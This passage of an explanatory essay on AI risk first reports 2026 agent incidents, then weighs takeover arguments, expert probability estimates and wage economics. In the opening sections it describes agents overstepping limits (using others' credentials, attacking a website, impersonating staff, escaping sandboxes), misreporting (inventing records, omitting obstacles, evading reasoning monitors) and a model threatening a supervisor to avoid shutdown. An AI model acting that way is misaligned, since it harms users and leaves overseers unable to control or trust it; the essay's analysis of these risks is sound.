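*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, described an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. The agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts. OpenAI's audits also found models that used other people's credentials to finish a job, or invented records to replace lost ones without telling the user.

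An experiment in October suggests how much the wording of a task matters. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian news report, the company Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task, which was to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. It told them repeatedly never to stop or give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark used in the task, and some posed as members of its staff. Trajectory Labs said nobody had told the agents to do either. It identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

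Many cases have been reported, but most are hard to interpret. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Manifold Security, which sells protection against such incidents, counted 59 public ones between July 2025 and September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version. METR's investigation is unusual in providing much information about why the agents acted as they did.

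### Means to a task, or power over people

These incidents leave little doubt that AI agents exceed their tasks. Sometimes they do so because they misread an instruction, as with the Slack alerts. A security executive quoted by ITPro said that such a system "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted". That explains many of the smaller incidents, but not the one at Hugging Face, where the agents identified the boundary and crossed it.

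There is also good evidence that agents seek means of completing their tasks, including means they don't immediately need. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample showed an interest in wider access or credentials, and some wrote about building up general capabilities for the whole group. This is the closest thing so far to instrumental convergence outside a thought experiment. Gallow found no bias towards acquiring resources in agents with random desires, but METR's agents had a particular goal and did seek resources.

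However, their goal was unusual. Success in a hacking test more or less means gaining access to other computers, so a model that is good at the test may look for access out of habit. The incident is weaker evidence about an agent whose job is to translate contracts. The case of the Philadelphia police suggests that agents with more routine work overstep too, but not that they accumulate power while doing it.

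By contrast, there is very little evidence that any of these systems wanted power over people. The agents at Hugging Face wrote a lot about deceiving a scorer and getting past automatic security checks, but hardly anything about evading humans. One agent, which had organised much of the earlier cheating, hoped among other things to find a route through Hugging Face's systems to the software it had to exploit. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after the agents it sent to look found no connection, though its run may just have ended. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have valued the access anyway. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin or end their own runs, because the results would help the others. This is evidence against the view that every agent will protect itself, but it is consistent with agents giving up their own runs for a shared goal.

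Claude's threat to the supervisor comes closest to an exception. Claude was trying to control a person, but the person was fictional, and Claude did so to prevent the shutdown.

Believers in the power-seeking argument can fairly reply that it never depended on machines wanting power for its own sake, and that an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test has already put its task ahead of other people's interests. On this view, the agent lacked the ability to do much more, and perhaps a task in which people were the obstacle. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, took this view of the attack on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, where she called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". METR's report doesn't go so far. The investigators did not study whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour, and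 we would need to know both to decide whether she is right.

The lack of evidence that AI agents aim to dominate humanity is somewhat reassuring about the agents of 2026, whose written reasoning was often very frank. It is less reassuring about cleverer agents, which might hide such an aim.

### How the developers rate the risk

Developers publish a system card with each important model, reporting tests of its abilities and behaviour. These cards give a calmer picture. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. The rating rests on several claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from known misalignment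 is low. The report lists among its limitations that models may be better at covert action, and more often aware of being tested, than Anthropic believes.

A "low" risk of catastrophe is compatible with many false murder tips, so the rating and the incidents don't contradict each other. The rating would be easier to trust if the companies weren't assessing their own systems, though outsiders do some of the testing. METR and the UK AI Security Institute both examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, and Anthropic again rated the risk as low.

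Anthropic also reported a large improvement in Mythos 5.2. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model contained. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. This is the best evidence against the premise that developers cannot train such behaviour away. However, 3.1 per cent is still more than fifty scenarios, and suspicions of being tested appeared in the output of Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, more often than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder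 to predict.

OpenAI's results are more mixed. In the company's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misalignment about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading systems that monitor a model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes these findings from the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment.

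He may be right, but models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. OpenAI's December article described a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to detect. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because a model that suspects a test treats the warning as part of the puzzle. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores can still help to rank models, even if they don't reliably predict how often any one of them will misbehave.

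## Whether machines could take control, and how likely experts think it is

The agents that attacked Hugging Face got deep into one company's systems, but people could take back any control they gained. Carlsmith warns that getting and keeping power is a large step beyond seeking it. A machine that wanted control would still need computers, money, and ways to affect the physical world, and people would be trying to stop it. Those who think a machine could manage this mostly cite its intelligence as the reason.

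### Gorillas and mice

Stuart Russell made the best-known comparison, with gorillas, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions because people are cleverer. Russell asks whether humans could stay in charge of machines cleverer than themselves, which he calls the gorilla problem.

Carlsmith finds a similar argument about chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Human power may also owe as much to accumulated culture and technology as to brains, since a lone, uneducated human would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. People also choose how to build and train their machines, a kind of control that apes never had over human evolution.

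The point about culture is not very reassuring, because a language model learns from a large part of what humans have written, and its owners can run thousands of copies. The last point is more reassuring, because gorillas never had the chance to design us. How much it helps that we design the machines depends on how well developers can control what they build.

### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines might get far ahead of us. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would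 be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

"Unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose machines do all the research and their ability first doubles in a year, though ability may not be a single quantity that can double. The next doubling could take less time because better machines work faster, or more time because the remaining problems may be harder.

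- If each doubling takes half as long as the last, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. They add up to two years, so ability would grow without limit in that time if nothing physical prevented it.
- If the two effects cancel out, each doubling takes a year, and progress is fast but steady.
- If the problems get harder faster than the machines get better, each doubling takes longer than the last.

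Good's argument depends on the first case, or something close to it, and his reasoning doesn't rule out the third. The time experiments take might also slow the machines down, since a cleverer researcher can't make a three-month training run finish in a day.

An intelligence explosion would matter for control because it could turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects the first developer to automate AI research to pull so far ahead that it could disarm everyone else. Another expects equally fast progress but expects the developer to lose control of the machines. The third expects AI to take over a great deal of work without overturning the economic and political order.

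Figures from 2026 give some support to both sides. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security, over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene.

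Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the harder task of working on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results.

Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen at a fairly steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. An intelligence explosion should make overall progress speed up, so this is decent evidence that none had started by September 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2027, because research that machines did in the summer of 2026 will mostly affect later models.

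### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods will kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers train AI systems but do not design their goals in detail. So a superintelligence could end up with odd goals, like the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests, or like humans, who evolved a taste for sugar and then invented sweeteners with no calories. Such a system, they argue, would have uses for the resources that keep us alive, and it would win any conflict. They can't say how it would win, but they don't think they need to, because someone playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict a single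 move.

The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If the program has to play without its queen and rooks, a decent club player should beat it. So we need to know what resources a superintelligence would start with, and how quickly it could get more.

Soares had argued earlier, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, that thinking is the main difficulty in gaining decisive power. He says a machine with an internet connection can get money anonymously and hire people it never meets, for instance to synthesise RNA. If it understood proteins well enough, it could design microscopic machines that spread silently into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. He also expects such abilities to arrive suddenly. To illustrate, he says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he could not do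 with a million hours of work by six-year-olds.

Carlsmith replied that technologies usually have poor early versions. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. He also found it harder to explain how a takeover would happen without such exotic technology, particularly if there are systems the machine can't hack into.

Soares is too confident that thinking alone would be enough. Biologists could not have worked out in advance much of what they learn from experiments, and a plan that needs untested machinery to work perfectly in eight billion people could easily fail. Soares can answer that a superintelligence would find some other way. That may be true, but the case then depends on the general claim about intelligence rather than on the nanomachines. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a prediction of extinction needs more explanation than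 a prediction of disaster. People live in many different places and adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Permanent loss of control would require less, because the machines could leave the survivors alone.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence does not by itself give a machine power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think a machine's power depends mostly on what people and institutions let it do. After a method is invented, somebody must turn it into a product, and organisations must then change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI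 to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In the meantime, they argue, people can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and install the equivalent of circuit breakers, so that even a misaligned system could do only limited harm.

The writer Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argued that people had taken up language models unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers' permission. Slow adoption in hospitals also offers little protection against a system that is still inside the company that made it.

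The Hugging Face attack is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view because the agents took access that nobody had given them. A defender could say that OpenAI had isolated the agents badly, and that better isolation is the sort of ordinary precaution *AI as Normal Technology* recommends. That is fair, but it requires safeguards to hold at every company, even as AI systems keep getting better at breaking them.

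Institutions sometimes respond to warnings. Carlsmith notes that accidents led some countries to cut back nuclear power, and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. His counterexample is climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus in the 1980s.

In a joint article in late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with members of the AI Futures Project that a sufficiently strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it in the near future. So the two groups disagree more about whether such a machine will arrive soon than about what it could do.

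### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, and they find four main ways.

1. **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. This has to rule out more than superintelligence, because millions of AI systems of human ability might be dangerous enough if they ran the economy and the weapons.
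2. **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. Every country would have to agree, despite the advantages of cheating, and the ban would have to last.
3. **Alignment.** Powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. The difficulty is that they may compete with us for resources and resent our efforts to control them, or at least work against those efforts.
4. **Oversight.** Some systems would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them. The more powerful the systems, the more reliable the detection has to be.

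Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this with tossing four coins, one after another, and surviving if any of them lands heads. The chance of destruction is the four chances of failure multiplied together, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed.

| Chance that each safeguard works if the earlier ones fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
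|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

For the alignment fan, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ only ninefold about each safeguard. (The paper says that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, which is a slip. It is about three times higher.)

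Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance still leaves a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, she must think that alignment or oversight would then have a more than 75 per cent chance of saving us.

The condition about earlier failures is easy to forget. If oversight would work half the time in general, but only one time in ten against systems that had already fooled the people trying to align them, the moderate optimist's estimate rises from 6.25 per cent to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 11 per cent.

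The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out a possible fifth safeguard, which is that well-behaved AI systems might hold dangerous ones in check. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this and agree that their method gives an upper bound, because there may be other unlisted ways to survive. They doubt that the bound is far too high. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, and she does miss it, the reason is probably on your list. That seems optimistic for a list covering several thousand years. A fifth safeguard that worked half the time would halve every figure in the table.

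"Destroyed" here covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover machines that govern us but leave us much personal freedom, so the chance of domination could be higher than any of these figures.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to disaster, and considers only the period up to 2070. The probabilities come from the original version of his report, finished in 2021, and each is conditional on the earlier steps happening.

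| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful, planning AI systems that understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
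| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith had raised this total to over 10 per cent by May 2022. He calls the numbers unstable and subjective, and says he offers them mainly because the phrase "significant risk" would be even less informative.

The total changes in proportion to the probability of each premise. If the third premise is 80 per cent likely instead of 40, the total doubles to about 10 per cent, and if it is 20 per cent likely, the total halves to 2.6 per cent. Someone who now takes the first two premises for granted but keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets just under 10 per cent. Raising the fifth premise from 40 to 95 per cent, with the other original figures unchanged, gives about 12 per cent.

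Soares assigned probabilities to a shorter, three-premise version of the argument. He estimated an 85 per cent chance that the systems would be feasible by 2070, a 95 per cent chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than unsafe ones, and a 95 per cent chance that the unsafe ones would cause a catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give 77 per cent. Carlsmith's figure for the same three premises was about 5 per cent, so the number of steps cannot explain the difference. They disagree about how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from a failure.

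### Whether chains of premises mislead

Soares also criticized the method for a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower final probability. Someone who gives every step 80 per cent gets 26 per cent after six steps and 7 per cent after twelve, even if the extra steps only come from splitting the original six.

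People may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true. If machines have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, then alignment has gone badly and people have failed to notice in time, so the next step may be more likely than it looks now. A disaster might also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if a company released a dangerous system by accident.

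Carlsmith raised all three problems himself, and he calls his total a lower bound because of the last one. He defends his method on the grounds that a single guess at the conclusion can hide how many things have to go wrong, which is a good reason to write the steps down. A sensible check is to make the estimate with both long and short versions of the argument, and to distrust it if the results disagree. Carlsmith did this and got similar answers, but he had deliberately adjusted his figures to be consistent, so the agreement is not independent support.

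He has two doubts that rearranging the premises would not resolve. Detailed predictions about the future are usually wrong, and most of the people he talks to about AI risk already worry about it.

### What researchers and forecasters say

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals. Companies were not yet widely selling language models as agents, so the answers are now more useful as a record of what researchers thought then than as a guide to current opinion.

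The Forecasting Research Institute held a prediction tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Individual researchers have also given figures, usually in interviews. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the fears that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described after winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. They include losing control of beings more intelligent than we are.

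| Who | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers in the same survey, asked a different question | October 2023 | The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% (median) |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
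| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | AI causes extinction within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

These figures answer different questions, so averaging them would be a mistake. In the two from AI Impacts, the median for AI causing the outcome through loss of control was twice the median for AI causing it in any way. That is odd, because loss of control is only one of those ways and can't be more likely than all of them together. The researchers were probably reacting to the wording more than reporting a probability they had worked out.

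AI researchers know how the systems work, but that doesn't make them good at predicting wars, laws or takeovers. Superforecasters have better records, though mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, and in 2022 they badly underestimated AI progress. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. It happened in July 2025. Underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't mean they also underestimated the risk of takeover or extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected.

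The institute's 2026 panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The institute suspects that the experts are underestimating progress. These forecasts don't cover whether people would lose control afterwards.

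Discussion has not brought the two sides much closer. In another of the institute's projects, people worried about AI and sceptics spent weeks discussing it. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 20 per cent, and the sceptics' about 0.1 per cent. Their disagreement may not be about current facts, since the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied rarely disagreed about those.

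A number such as Hinton's is therefore best taken as a summary of his considered belief, and as good evidence that an informed person can take the danger seriously. It is poor evidence that the true risk is 10 per cent rather than 2 or 40, because there are no observed cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate how often they lose control. The separate premises are easier to test, since people can measure over the next few years whether automated research speeds up progress and whether training removes the tendency to seize access.

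## Being superseded without a takeover

The intellectuals whom Turing teased in 1951 were afraid of losing their jobs, which machines could take without conquering anyone. Machines could supersede us in three ways. They might surpass us at intellectual work, displace us from our jobs and other roles in society, or replace us, so that no humans remain. People who worry about one of these often come to worry about all three, but none of them leads to another by itself.

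Machines surpassed us at chess in the 1990s, and grandmasters still make a living from it. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post by the economics writer Noah Smith, gives an example from ordinary work. A venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary still employs the secretary, because doing the typing himself would leave him less time for deals.

Humans could lose their work to machines without dying out. Cars and tractors took nearly all the horse's work, and the number of horses fell steeply, but millions remain, many of them kept for pleasure. A species also doesn't die out merely because a cleverer one has arrived. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. This is only mildly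 comforting, because horseshoe crabs compete with us for very little, and humans have exterminated many other animals just by farming the land they lived on.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how machines might displace us without a sudden takeover. It gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to do the work. Nobody has seen what happens when that need disappears.

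Companies need workers, so they have to pay wages, and workers' spending gives companies a reason to make what workers want. If machines do the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, so does the share of spending that ordinary people control. Companies will then earn more by selling to whoever owns the machines, or to other companies' machines, than by selling ordinary people shoes and bread.

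Culture has also depended on people, because ideas need human minds to spread. An idea that is bad enough for its believers therefore tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, have almost vanished. AI systems could write, choose and pass on stories and ideologies without human carriers, which would weaken this check on harmful ideas. I find this the least convincing part of the argument, because the check was never very strong. Duelling and smoking were both common for centuries even though they killed people.

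States need people to pay taxes, fight and keep records, and this gives people some power over their rulers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that relies on machines for this work with rentier states, whose governments get their money from oil or other resources and have less need to care what their citizens think. A government that taxed a few AI companies and policed the country with machines would be in much the same position.

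These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby for laws that suited them, and a government that depended on their taxes would be inclined to listen. This argument doesn't depend on the one about instrumental convergence, because it doesn't require anyone to intend the result or any machine to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could leave people unable to secure even their own survival.

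They distinguish this absolute disempowerment from a relative kind, in which people may get richer while controlling less and less of what happens. Economists have found that wages and workers' share of income can move in opposite directions. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the share of American national income going to workers fell from 67.8 to 58.4 per cent between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower the share again but raise average wages.

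*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the conditions under which more AI lowers workers' share of income and the conditions under which it lowers their wages. Both depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap workers for AI when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is 2, for example, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of AI leads employers to use 2 per cent more AI relative to workers. In this model, more AI lowers workers' share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, people are better paid but less important to the economy. If machines could replace any worker one for one, the elasticity would be far above 3, so both wages and workers' share of income would fall.

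### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them lose their jobs and their influence without forming a party, going on strike or breaking anything. He makes the same complaint about a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, build up until society collapses. She compares society to a frog in slowly heating water. (Real frogs jump out.)

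Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence might cause upheaval before any superintelligence existed. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

He is right that a forecast that leaves out resistance is incomplete. But strikes and mutinies work because employers need their workers and generals need their soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose this kind of power. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, while most of the work still depends on humans. Unfortunately, it is also harder to organise then, because most people still have their jobs and the machines are making many things cheaper.

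### Comparative advantage

Many economists would reject the argument before it got to the state, because they doubt that people would run out of paid work. They usually cite comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage at a task if he gives up less by doing it than somebody else would, and he can have one even if he is worse than everybody at everything.

Suppose that an economy produces only medical appointments and engineering designs, and that machines are better at both. (The example adapts one from Noahpinion, in which AI is five times as productive as a human doctor but more valuable still as an engineer.)

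| | Appointments per hour | or designs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 5 | 20 |
| One human | 1 | 1 |

A machine gives up four designs for every appointment, while a human gives up only one. Suppose there are 100 machines and 100 people, and patients need 100 appointments an hour. If machines see the patients, 20 of them are needed, and the other 80 produce 1,600 designs an hour while the people produce 100, for a total of 1,700. If people see the patients, all 100 machines can work on designs and produce 2,000. More gets done when humans practice medicine, even though they are much worse at it. A human doctor can charge up to the value of four designs for an appointment before a machine becomes cheaper.

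This relies on there being only 100 machines. Suppose instead that anyone can make another copy for little more than the energy needed to run it. Food and shelter take energy too, so we can measure all prices in energy.

| | Machines are scarce | Machines are cheap to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of machine time | 20 | 1 |
| Most that a human can charge for an appointment | 4 | 0.2 |
| Most that a human can earn in eight hours | 32 | 1.6 |
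| Cost of a day's food and shelter | 4 | 4 |

If a machine sees five patients an hour, a human doctor can't charge more per patient than a fifth of the price of a machine-hour. When that price falls from 20 to 1, the most she can earn from eight patients a day falls from 32 to 1.6, and she needs 4 a day to live. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine and can still find patients, but she can't live on what she earns. Her wage buys as many engineering designs as before, because designs have become cheaper too, but much less of anything that machines can't make more plentiful.

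### How low wages could go

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general argument for machines, including robots, that can do every kind of human work. He uses a standard formula for what an economy produces:

Y = A L<sup>a</sup> K<sup>b</sup> W<sup>c</sup>

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (including the machines'), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is aAL<sup>a−1</sup>K<sup>b</sup>W<sup>c</sup>. If labour and capital both double while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by 2<sup>−c</sup>.

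If c is 0.1, for instance, each doubling cuts wages by about 7 per cent, so wages have halved by the time labour and capital have grown a thousandfold. But better technology raises wages, and in this case doubling A over the whole period would be enough to cancel the loss. Barnett therefore thinks wages could well rise for many years after such machines arrive. He expects them to fall eventually because technology cannot improve for ever. Even growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

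Barnett also explains why starvation would not stop wages from falling. Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages dropped below what workers needed to live, some of them died, and the resulting shortage pushed wages up again. If machines can do the work, there is no shortage, and wages can fall to what it costs to run a machine. He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

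In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result about wages, but with less alarm. He finds that if computers can do all valuable work, a person's wage tends towards the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is a fifth of a machine-hour in the example above. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. But he thinks humans might keep doing a lot of work because automating it would not be worthwhile. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, he suggests that the economy could keep growing without many of the jobs people do now, and that these "may never be automated."

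On either account, wages depend on how scarce computing power remains. Noah Smith argues that people will find valuable new uses for however much there is, so some work will always be left over for humans. He adds that chips are hard to make for reasons besides energy, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. This is a decent reason to expect human jobs to last, but it doesn't guarantee that wages will stay above any particular level. Smith accepts this, so he and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. In his introduction to the reposted article, Smith says the real danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy", and he favours some legal limit on data centres.

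### Owning the machines and voting

Low wages would matter much less if people had other income. Barnett says he is not predicting that humans will starve, because they could live on dividends, government benefits or charity. If people own the machines, they also own what the machines produce, and voters could tax the owners to support everyone else.

As things stand, though, "us" would be a small group. Most people own little apart from a home and perhaps a pension, and those without shares would get no dividends and have to rely on the state, which could stop paying them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the whole burden onto governments just when governments have stopped needing their citizens for taxes or defence.

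The clearest evidence against this worry is the treatment of pensioners. They do little paid work and most would make poor soldiers, but they do rather well in rich democracies because they vote. Norway's oil has not made its government indifferent to Norwegians either. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and pensioners have working children who expect to grow old themselves. These cases suggest that good institutions can outlive the need that helped create them, at least for some decades and while most people still work. They are also a reason to settle who will share in the machines' income before workers lose their bargaining power.

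Ownership may protect people less than they expect. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who has argued that owning capital will not prevent disempowerment. Many landed aristocrats kept their estates for generations after commerce and industry had overtaken land as sources of wealth, and those who could not manage the new kinds of wealth gradually sold their land. Human shareholders whose machines made all the decisions might likewise approve accounts they could not understand. They would be rich for a while but would control their companies mostly in name.

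### Jobs in 2026

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no sign of widespread job losses in payroll records that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. This gap has widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025. They find no comparable gap among more experienced workers.

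The 19 per cent is a gap between employment in the exposed jobs and in the less exposed ones, not the share of these young people who have lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a gap of 19 per cent would put employment in the exposed jobs at about 89. Companies could produce such a gap by hiring fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI has caused. According to Fortune, critics challenged the original findings as soon as they appeared, although the researchers had tried to allow for other economic shocks. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that others have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That supports the finding, but the date makes the cause less clear. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and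 American interest rates had been rising since March, which tends to slow hiring. Brookings, which describes the research as "still in the first inning", explains that studies of this kind compare jobs by how exposed they are to AI. Anything else that hit the same jobs could therefore be mistaken for an effect of AI. But an interest-rate shock should fade, and the gap has kept growing, so on balance AI probably accounts for a good part of it.

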